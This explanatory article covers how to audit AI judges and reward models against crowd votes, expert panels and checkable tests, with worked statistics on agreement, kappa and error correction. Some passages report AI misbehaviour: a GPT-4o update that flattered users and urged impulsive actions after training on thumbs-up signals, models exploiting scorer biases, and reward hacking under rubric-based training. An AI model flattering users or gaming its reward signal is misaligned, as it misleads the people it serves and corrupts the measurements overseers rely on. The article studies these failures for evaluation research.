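# Crowd votes, expert panels and checkable outcomes as references for auditing AI judges

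## Why a judge needs an outside reference

A language-model judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that people use to evaluate the outputs of other AI systems. Someone writes a prompt containing a question, one or more answers and some criteria, and the model replies with a verdict, such as a score out of ten, a pass or fail, or the better of two answers. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines the practice to include judging actions and decisions as well as texts, as long as the model works from rules, criteria or preferences set in advance.

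A reward model does much the same job as a judge, but inside the training of another model. Developers typically build one by further training a language model on records of which of two answers people preferred, so that it can give any answer a score. The other model then learns to write answers that score highly. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) treats judges and reward models as distinct but converging, because developers can also train a model on a judge's preferences.

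AI judges spread because human evaluation is slow. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, timed twenty graduate-level researchers and found that comparing two answers took them between seven and ten minutes on average, depending on how close the answers were. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges for a single study. At seven minutes each, one person working full time would need more than thirty years to produce that many. The documentation guidelines *LLJ Cards*, by Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), sort the uses of judges into three categories: labelling data, supplying the reward in training, and evaluating finished systems. Developers also use judges to pick the best of several candidate answers before the user sees any.

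### When a judge errs and nobody notices

The harm from a judge's errors depends on how the judge is used. If it ranks models wrongly, a buyer may choose the weaker product. If it picks the wrong candidate answer, the user gets a bad one even though a good one was available.

Errors do more harm in training, because the model adapts to them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training loop in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. Because the update depends only on the ratings, if the scorer overrates some feature of an answer, training produces more of that feature. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that random mistakes mostly slow learning, while mistakes that the model can learn to trigger may stall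 it or make it collapse.

An error of this kind can stay hidden for months. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for an optional "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company examined, that signal tended to give higher scores to answers with creature words. The habit spread to conversations where nobody had chosen that personality, and GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause. A scorer that slightly overrated confident-sounding medical advice would leave no marker as easy to count as creature words.

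### The regress problem

Another AI judge can review a judge's verdicts, but it may also be wrong, even if it is a newer and stronger model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), one model graded answers during training, and a stronger "gold" judge graded the same answers at intervals to check whether the training scores still meant anything. The gold judge is also a language model, and the paper concedes that one of its tests cannot by itself rule out that the gold judge's errors change along with the trained model. The problem is sharper in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), where judges with a list of criteria preferred the model after training, while judges without the list preferred the model before training. Another judge could agree with either group but could not show which was right.

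Checking a judge only against another judge creates a regress problem, because the second judge also needs checking, and so does any judge added after it. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) describes these "infinite monitoring chains" in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* and works out what they can establish by logic alone. If two judges disagree about whether an answer is correct, we know without an answer key that at least one of them is wrong. But if they agree, logic cannot show whether both are right or both are wrong.

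Putting a very strong model at the end of the chain does not help either. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI oversight, points out that even a finite chain of ever sharper evaluators can fail for lack of grounding, because nobody has certified that any of them is adequate.

One might hope to escape by numbers instead. If nine judges make their mistakes on different items, a majority vote will correct most of the mistakes. Everything hangs on "different items". A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

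effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

How many independent votes a panel of AI judges is worth depends on φ (phi), the average correlation between the errors of any two judges. Nine judges are worth nine votes if φ is 0, but only one if φ is 1. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ at 0.39 for nine judges from seven model families, which makes that panel worth about two votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts another panel of ten judges at about 3.5 votes, and found that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. A likely reason is that developers train these models on overlapping text with similar methods. A unanimous panel is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and weakest on items where all the models are prone to the same error.

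### Audit, reference, gold label, independence

The regress stops at labels whose errors have a different origin from the judge's. A program crashes on a test input regardless of any model's opinion of it. A tired engineer may misread a line of code, but a language model has no particular reason to fail on the same line. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) makes this difference in origin the test of a usable standard. By that test, an answer from another language model is external to the system under evaluation but not independent of it, because the same kind of mechanism produces the errors of both. Yin allows a chain of checks to end at a formal system that settles the question by computation, at a definition, or at an agreed standard such as the units used to calibrate laboratory instruments.

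An audit compares a judge's verdicts with a reference to estimate how often, and in what way, the judge is wrong. Researchers also call this meta-evaluation, which typically means comparison with human judgments, according to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026). The reference is whatever supplies the labels, whether votes, expert verdicts or test results. A gold label is the single label per item that the audit treats as correct. Calling something "gold" doesn't guarantee its quality, and *Rubric Dropout* uses the term for a language model.

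A reference is independent if its errors do not come from the judge or from causes that the judge shares. Human verdicts can lack this independence, as other models' verdicts can. An engineer who sees the judge's verdict before giving her own may simply follow it. If developers trained a reward model on ordinary users' votes, new votes from similar users will reflect the same tastes, so the model and the voters will agree on those tastes whether or not they are good.

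Something like this probably happened at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Before the launch, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But user approval had helped cause the problem, so it was a poor way to detect it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, began to withdraw it three days later, and has since called the release the wrong decision.

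A reference can be more or less independent of the judge, and independence does not make it accurate. A coin toss, for example, is independent of every judge but useless as a reference. A reference has to track the quality in question reasonably well, and its errors have to occur on different cases from the judge's.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* holds that any standard belongs to some limited agent, so no privileged standard exists for certifying the rest. That may well be true, but an audit does not need a certified reference. If the judge's errors and the reference's errors have different causes, frequent agreement between the two is hard to explain unless both are usually right. Such agreement is therefore evidence even if neither is beyond doubt. Yin concedes that a formal check settles whether an output has a stated property but not whether that property was the right one to state,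 and this objection is harder to set aside.

### Reliability and validity

Suppose a judge reads the answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" a hundred times and passes it each time. The judge is perfectly consistent on this item, but it is wrong every time because the capital is Canberra.

Reliability is how closely repeated or separate ratings of the same item agree. Validity is how well ratings track what they are meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links reliability to random errors, which make results vary from run to run, and validity to systematic errors, or biases. Repeating the ratings exposes random errors but not biases, which recur each time.

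Norman and colleagues observe that a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first would earn a perfect score for repeatability, and they found a milder form of this bias in two judges already in commercial use. Swapping the order of the answers would expose it. Feng and colleagues built a test suite from checks of this kind. A judge's verdict should stay the same after the swap, and a judge that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The checks need no human labels, and across thirteen models the results correlated strongly with accuracy on two benchmarks that do have labels. This is good evidence that inconsistent judges also tend to be inaccurate. Yet a judge that consistently believes Sydney is the capital of Australia could pass every check, and Feng and colleagues needed outside labels to show that the checks were informative.

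In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a judge that is only stable to a thermometer stuck at one reading. For a judge to be valid, they require its verdict to stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged and to change when an edit alters that quality. Repeating a question tests neither requirement. Their experiment used small edits to scientific claims, and people decided which edits changed the correct verdict. If a model had decided, the experiment would have tested a model against itself.

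A judge's scores can also be valid for one use and not for another. Chehbouni and colleagues complain that people often treat a judge as permanently validated and then apply it to new tasks. A judge that ranks news summaries well may be poor at spotting unsafe advice, and an audit on summaries would not reveal that weakness.

### One coding request, three verdicts

What a judge should track is often less obvious than it is for a question about the capital of Australia. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a Python function that removes repeated email addresses from a list and keeps the rest in their original order. A judge compares two answers and prefers answer A.

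Answer A goes through the list and adds each address to a new list unless it is already there. It comes with comments, a short explanation and an example of use. Answer B is a single line, `list(dict.fromkeys(emails))`, with no explanation.

Ordinary users who see the two answers side by side might well vote for A, because they can follow it and the example shows them what to expect. Their votes are a crowd preference, which is the choice ordinary users or paid non-experts make between two answers.

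An experienced engineer prefers B because A searches the whole new list again for every address. With 200,000 different addresses, A needs about 20 billion comparisons, whereas B uses a structure that finds an address almost at once. Several engineers who rate the answers separately form an expert panel. When they disagree, they may discuss the case or let another expert decide, a step called adjudication.

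Finally, someone tests both answers by running them on five short lists, and a script compares each output with the expected one. Both answers pass all five tests. The test run is a checkable outcome, meaning that a procedure or an event settles the result and, once the tests exist, no rater's opinion affects it.

The users vote for A, the engineer chooses B, and the tests show no difference. None of these results is a mistake, because each measures something different. The users decided which reply helped them more, the engineer decided which code she would put into a system that has to keep running, and the tests checked whether each function returns the right output for five particular lists. Changing the question can change the verdict. For example, answer A fails a test with 200,000 different addresses and a time limit of one second.

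For such cases, Tan and colleagues propose that a judge check first whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then consider style. Here both answers follow the instruction and pass the tests, so A wins on style. The engineer would object that speed is part of correctness when the list is long, and the rule alone can't show that she is wrong. Whether she is depends on what the judge is used for. Preferring A is sound if the judge selects replies for people learning Python, but it is an error if the judge approves code for a company's mailing system, and an audit against the five tests would miss that error.

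## How errors in the reference distort an audit

The five tests in the coding example passed a function that was too slow for the mailing system. Every reference has faults, and simple arithmetic shows how they affect an audit. In the simplest case, the judge and the reference each pass or fail every answer, and the auditor counts how often they agree.

### Errors on different items

Let a be the judge's accuracy, meaning the share of items it gets right, and r the reference's accuracy. Suppose their errors are independent, so that the judge is no more likely to fail on an item because the reference failed there. Then:

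measured agreement = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

If a judge is right 90% of the time, the reference is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 of the items. The first product is the share that both get right. The second is the share that both get wrong, which counts as agreement because there are only two possible verdicts. Even a perfect judge scores only 0.80, because it disagrees with the reference wherever the reference is wrong.

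An auditor who knows r can run the formula backwards and recover a = (agreement + r − 1) / (2r − 1), which gives 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90 in this example. Usually nobody knows r exactly, but the better judge still tends to come out ahead. Each point of difference in true accuracy shows up as 2r − 1 points of difference in agreement, or 0.6 points here. (At r = 0.5 the reference is a coin toss, and every judge scores 0.50.)

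Smaller differences take more items to detect, so telling two judges apart with this reference takes about 2.8 times as many items as with a perfect one (1 / 0.6² ≈ 2.8). Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, worked out how many noisily labelled items are needed to match one perfectly labelled item, and found that the number can be surprisingly low for realistic error rates.

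### Errors on the same items

A judge that copied every verdict of the same reference, mistakes included, would be right only 80% of the time, but it would score 1.00 and beat the perfect judge.

| Judge | True accuracy | Agreement with a reference that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Errs independently of the reference | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Shares half of the reference's errors | 0.80 | 0.80 |
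| Copies the reference | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The third judge in the table is wrong on 20 items in 100, and the reference is also wrong on 10 of those. The judge and the reference are both right on 70 items and both wrong on 10, so they agree on 80, as often as the perfect judge agrees with the reference.

Errors that the reference shares with a judge are worse than random ones. Random errors lower the scores of good judges and narrow the gaps between judges, but a larger sample makes up for that. Shared errors can put the worse judge first, and increasing the sample size then only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

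Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an imperfect older one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which a new test detects 80% of sick patients, while the older test misses half of them but never flags a healthy person. If the two tests miss patients independently, the comparison gives the correct figure of 80%. If their results among the sick have a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* reports more generally that independent errors commonly make a test look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better.

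An auditor who doesn't know how the judge's errors overlap with the reference's can only put bounds on the judge's accuracy. Suppose the reference is right 80% of the time and the measured agreement is 0.74. The judge's true accuracy could be as high as 0.94, if it avoided all of the reference's mistakes, or as low as 0.54, if it repeated them all. Lam and Stork derived bounds for this situation too. The range runs from nearly useless to very good, so most of the information in an audit comes from assuming that the errors are independent. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* considers that assumption reasonable if, for example, the two tests work by different mechanisms.

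Two language models' errors are not independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested three leading models from different companies, each right on 91 to 93% of items. All three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the average correlation between their errors, φ, was 0.56. This correlation raises expected agreement by 2φ√(a(1 − a)r(1 − r)), where a is the judge's accuracy and r is the reference's. Two models that are each right 92% of the time would agree on about 85% of items if their errors were independent, but on about 94% with this correlation. A perfect judge would agree with either model on only 92% of items, so it would score lower than the other model.

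Human labels also lose their independence when people see a model's suggestions first. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators who worked alone agreed with a model's labels 43.9% of the time on average, and those who saw its suggestions agreed 71.5% of the time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The suggestions made them more confident but not faster. When the researchers scored the model against these assisted labels, its F1 (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms) rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels. Part of that increase may be real, because some suggestions may have corrected human mistakes, but an auditor who has only the assisted labels can't tell how much.

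### Agreement by chance

Two raters can agree often without reading the answers at all. If each passes 80% of items at random, both will pass 64% of them and both will fail 4%, so they will agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this chance level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. If a judge and a reference each pass 80% of items, they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A judge that passed every answer would also agree with this reference on 80% of items, but its kappa would be 0.

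Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all items have the same label. If a reference passes 49 answers out of 50 and the judge passes all 50, they agree on 98% of the answers, but kappa is 0. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement and two alternative measures instead of kappa because its validation sets are lopsided by design. The zero is still a useful warning, since a sample with one bad answer can hardly show whether a judge recognizes bad answers.

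Kappa also does nothing about shared errors. A judge that copies its reference has a kappa of 1.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues calculated kappa for judges from nine providers against three sets of human or objective labels. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of two answers, labelled with experts' preferences, JudgeBench has 350 items labelled for correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is designated as better. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the experts 79 to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement for every judge, including the newest.

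The paper attributes this drop to chance agreement, but chance explains only a small part of it. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (A, B or a tie), and the paper puts chance agreement at about one third. An agreement of 0.85 would then give a kappa of about 0.78, not the reported 0.48. The gap probably arises because the raw figure excludes items that the experts called a tie, while the kappa calculation seems to include them. If so, much of the drop reflects how poorly the judges predict ties. On JudgeBench, chance explains the drop much better. GPT-4o agreed with the labels on 66.7% of items, which gives an expected kappa of 0.33 if chance agreement is one half, and the reported value is 0.31.

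The ranking of the judges depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. (The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its table of ranks shows 15.) Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were near the top on all three benchmarks. This is partly because the MT-Bench kappas are so close together that a tiny difference moves a judge several places, whereas the JudgeBench kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88. Noisy labels would narrow the range of MT-Bench scores in this way. But the two benchmarks also measure different things, since MT-Bench records which answer experts preferred and JudgeBench records which answer is correct.

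Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two commercial judges that were highly repeatable yet favoured one answer position. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of the judges tested for it, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the strongest position bias. It chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time when each pair appeared in both orders. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.988 and about 62 or 63%. All the judges ran at the setting that minimizes randomness, so high repeatability was to be expected. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a starker case in a small judge, LLaMA-3-8B. It gave exactly the same score three times in a row to 97.3% of answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average rating of nine people.

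### Correcting a judge's score

A single accuracy figure hides which kind of error a judge makes. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. With both numbers, an auditor can correct a score that the judge has produced, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted to AI judges:

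true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 62% of a chatbot's answers, and an audit estimated the judge's sensitivity at 0.9 and its specificity at 0.8. The corrected rate is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60. If 60 of 100 answers are good, the judge passes 54 of the good ones and 8 of the 40 bad ones, for a total of 62.

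The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, but they don't for very weak or very strong chatbots. The same judge would pass 34% of the answers from a chatbot that is right 20% of the time, and 83% of the answers from one that is right 90% of the time. Its raw scores overstate the accuracy of weak chatbots and understate that of strong ones, so a true gap of 70 points appears as 49.

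The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell good answers from bad. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other numbers. A judge can have a small J and still look accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) found this when eight models checked each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the questions, so a judge that passed every answer would have done almost as well.

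Choi and colleagues also asked whether the correction saves any human work. In theory, estimating Claude Sonnet 5's error rates on those answers takes four times as many human labels as having people check a random sample of GPT-5.5's answers directly, for the same precision. The correction saved labels for only 6 of the 56 pairs of models on that test. In the worked example above, the two methods are about equally precise with 200 human labels. Labelling 100 good and 100 bad answers to estimate the judge's error rates gives the corrected 0.60 a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, even with unlimited judge verdicts. Checking 200 random answers without using the judge gives about the same margin. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges beat direct human evaluation on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two answers, although one judge did on an easier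 benchmark.

### What the correction assumes about the human labels

Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth, and assume that people either agree or have a set way to resolve disagreements. If the labels contain errors, the formula estimates the share of answers that people would pass rather than the share that are good. Suppose the people in the example mislabel 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, independently of the judge. Against their labels, the judge's sensitivity appears to be 0.85 and its specificity 0.70. With these values, the formula gives 0.58, while the true share of good answers is 0.60.

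The correction converts the judge's score into the score the human labellers would have given. If the labellers are good, that score is nearly correct. If they just approved all the judge's suggestions, the judge's apparent sensitivity and specificity are both 1, and the corrected score is the same as the raw score, 0.62.

### When the audit sample differs from real use

The share of good answers in an audit sample can differ from the share in actual use. Sensitivity and specificity don't change for that reason alone, because the first is measured only on good answers and the second only on bad ones, so the formula still works. Other figures do change, such as the share of passed answers that are good. For the example judge, that share is 82% if half the answers in the audit are good, but 33% if only a tenth are good in actual use. Someone using the judge to filter a weak model's outputs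 could then get two bad answers for every good one, even though the audit looked fine.

A simpler correction is to measure how much the judge's average differs from the human average in the audit and subtract the difference. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combine a few human labels with many model verdicts. In the example, the judge overstates the rate by 2 points when 60% of answers are good. Subtracting 2 points from the 34% it gives the weak chatbot leaves 32%, but the true rate is 20%. Lee and colleagues show that these methods give wrong estimates whenever the share of good answers changes.

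Their own method instead assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the answers in actual use are more persuasive than those in the audit, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The judge now passes 70% of answers instead of 62%, and the formula, still using the old specificity, adjusts this to 71%. The true rate is still 60%, so the correction has made the estimate slightly worse.

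Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found larger shifts than this between two models answering the same questions. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics the gap was much smaller, at 0.52 against 0.40. When error rates taken from one model's answers were applied to both, one biology comparison gave a confident but wrong result about which model was better. Lee and colleagues expect error rates to be stable because the judge and prompt stay the same, but here the error rates differed even though both were unchanged.

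High agreement with people does not remove this danger. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated researchers who validate a judge against human ratings and then run significance tests on its raw scores. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest where agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because even a slight bias towards one system looks statistically significant when the judge's scores have little random noise.

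The remedy is to have people label a sample of each system's answers. In Fiedler's simulations, prediction-powered estimates with separate labels for each model stayed reliable even when the judge's error rates differed between models. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. Both approaches need more human labels. Even an auditor who wants to reuse one set of error rates needs some labels for each model to check that the rates match.

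## Crowd preferences

Correcting an AI judge takes human labels. The cheapest come from ordinary users, who will compare answers without pay if a website gives them free access to new models. The best-known site that collects these votes is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. It had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and more than 3 million votes by the time *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined it.

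### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types any prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The vote becomes a label that records one person's preference between two answers to one prompt. Usually nobody else votes on the same two answers, so there is no second opinion to show whether the vote was careful or careless.

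Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site turns these labels into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each AI model gets a score s, and the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

A computer then finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their comparisons and B beats C in 64%. The odds are 1.5 to 1 and about 1.8 to 1, and the formula multiplies them, so A should beat C about 73% of the time even if the two have never been compared. Leaderboards usually rescale the scores so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, which makes a 100-point lead equivalent to winning 64% of the time.

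A single score per model is convenient, but it hides how a model's quality varies by task. For example, the score of a model that writes good poems and bad code depends on how many visitors ask for poems.

### Two ways to score a judge

An auditor can show a judge the pairs of answers the crowd voted on and count how many votes it matches, usually leaving out ties. Guessing would match about half the votes. The auditor can also rank the AI models by the judge's verdicts and compare that ranking with the crowd's. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

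A judge can look far better when its ranking of models is compared with the users' ranking than when its choices are compared with single votes. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (RLHF is training with a reward model built on human preferences), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o as a judge on votes about 20 models. GPT-4o matched only 67.7% of the single votes, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the users' ranking.

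A judge that often disagrees with individual votes can still rank models as the crowd does, mostly because its errors average out. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users prefer model A to model B, and a judge agrees with 67% of the votes on each side. It picks A for 402 of the 600 users who chose A and for 132 of the 400 who chose B. A therefore gets 534 of the judge's 1,000 picks and ranks above B, as it did with the users.

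A bias can even help a judge rank models. If stronger models tend to write longer answers, a judge that favors longer answers and considers nothing else will rank the models well. It will be much less useful for choosing among several answers from the same model, which is what a reward model has to do in training. A high rank correlation is therefore good evidence that a judge can rank models, but weak evidence that it can do other tasks.

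A judge's accuracy against single votes is hard to interpret because users disagree with one another, so even an ideal judge would score well below 100%. That judge's exact score is unknown because each pair of answers gets only one vote.

### GPT-4 and people in 2023

An early and influential argument for AI judges was that they agree with people. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), six models answered the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, compared with 81% between two people. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with the voter 87% of the time, but there was no figure for agreement between people.

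These percentages exclude ties and every case in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. If such cases count as ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time on the first question of each pair, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Excluding them raises an unstable judge's agreement rate, because it drops the cases that were hard for the judge. With these exclusions, GPT-3.5 reached 83% agreement on Arena, but on only about half of the votes.

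Agreement also depends on which models the judge compares. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, and the six models ranged from GPT-4 itself to the weak LLaMA-13B. A year later, GPT-4o had 67.7% agreement on 20 strong models, as one would expect without the easy pairs.

A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, just by departing from the consensus less often than one person does. Suppose that each rater departs from the consensus at random. If two raters agree 81% of the time, each must match the consensus about 89% of the time, and a judge that agrees with them 85% of the time must match it about 94% of the time. This calculation treats all items as equally hard, which they aren't, but it still shows that the effect is possible.

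So the result is good evidence that GPT-4 could replace one more rater of the same kind. It doesn't show that the raters' consensus was right, and GPT-4 judged some questions with right answers poorly. On ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt. Zheng and colleagues also showed GPT-4's verdict to raters who had disagreed with it, who found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better, but a judge that was persuasive and wrong might have produced the same percentages.

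### Preference Proxy Evaluations

A reward model is good if it leads to a good trained model, but finding that out requires training one. Frick and colleagues built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to see which tests best predict the result without that training. One part contains 16,038 votes from Arena. The other contains 2,555 prompts from five existing benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from a single model, and a program marked every answer right or wrong. A reward model does well on this part if it scores the right answers above the wrong ones.

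The researchers then ran the expensive test as well. The base model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored them all. For each reward model and prompt, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with another picked at random. They then used direct preference optimization to train the base model to make the highest-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely. This gave nine versions of Llama that differed only in the reward model used to select their training answers. For six days in September 2024, visitors to Arena compared these versions with each other and with three unmodified models, and cast 12,190 votes.

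The best version scored 1216 and the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 1178, so the best version would win about 55% of comparisons between the two. Four of the nine versions scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. The best predictor of these scores was how often a reward model had matched individual votes in the first half of PPE, with a correlation of about 0.77. Accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones predicted the scores less well, and rank correlation, the measure on which GPT-4o did so well, barely predicted them. These findings rest on only nine data points, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95.

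The finding is also partly circular, because votes from Arena predicted other votes from Arena. Of the 8,000 training prompts, 7,000 came from the same pool of 50,000 comparisons as the 16,038 votes. If Arena's users overrate some feature of an answer, a reward model that also overrates it will match the first set of votes better. Llama trained with that reward model will then show the feature more often and win more of the second set. If the researchers had ranked the nine versions by exam results instead, the correctness half might well have been the better predictor.

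The circle isn't complete. The later votes were about new answers from newly trained models, and a reward model could have matched the old votes and still failed in training. (Some of the paper's authors also helped to build the winning reward model, Athene-RM-70B.)

### Style control

One feature that users may overrate is style. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) asked why GPT-4o mini ranked so high on Arena and Claude so low. LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, adjusted the ranking for length and markdown, the code that produces headings, lists and bold text. The adjustment, known as style control, adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

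P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A − γ × d))

Here d is the difference in style between the two answers, for example in length, and γ (gamma) is how strongly votes depend on that difference. The fit estimates γ together with the scores, so each score describes how well a model does against an opponent that writes in the same style. Adjusting for style changed the ranking noticeably.

Frick and colleagues repeated their analysis with scores adjusted for length and markdown. Agreement with the old votes now predicted the new votes slightly less well, while the correctness half of PPE predicted them exactly as well as before. This is what one would expect if shared taste had inflated the first result. But the effect was small. The best version's lead over the original Llama shrank from 38 points to 32, so length and markdown account for about a sixth of the original lead. The remaining 32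 points would still include the effect of any shared taste for confidence, warmth or flattery.

### Bold text, warmth and flattery

More recently, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes on answers in French from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. They adjusted for formatting, length, vocabulary and sentence structure together. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. Between two evenly matched models, that raises the chance of a win from 50% to about 53%. The corresponding increase in odds for more varied vocabulary was 17%.

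Such small effects can reorder a leaderboard when many models have similar scores. After the full adjustment, 36 of 116 models moved by ten places or more. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

The evidence doesn't support treating the adjusted ranking as the true one. If style were only a distortion, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The difference between the first two is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that adjusting for formatting makes the ranking less accurate. Better models may organize their answers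 better, in which case style control removes real differences in quality along with the bias.

An AI judge can have the same preference as the crowd, but a stronger one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this on 30 pairs that set markdown against plain prose. Two people chose the markdown side 57% of the time, too close to half to show any preference in so small a sample. Four of five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. An audit against human votes would have exposed these judges' bias, even if the voters had a slight bias in the same direction.

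Flattery is harder to count than bold text. The organizers of the French site warn in *compar:IA* (2026) that longer, more confident and more conversational answers may win votes even if their information is no better, and that some users may not read both answers. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended Arena's style control to emojis and emotional tone because recent models on the site seemed more expressive than older ones. But Arena concedes that a positive tone may go together with a good answer, so this adjustment can't separate charm from quality any better than the one for markdown. The clearest evidence that user approval can reward flattery is still the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

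### Changing standards and bad votes

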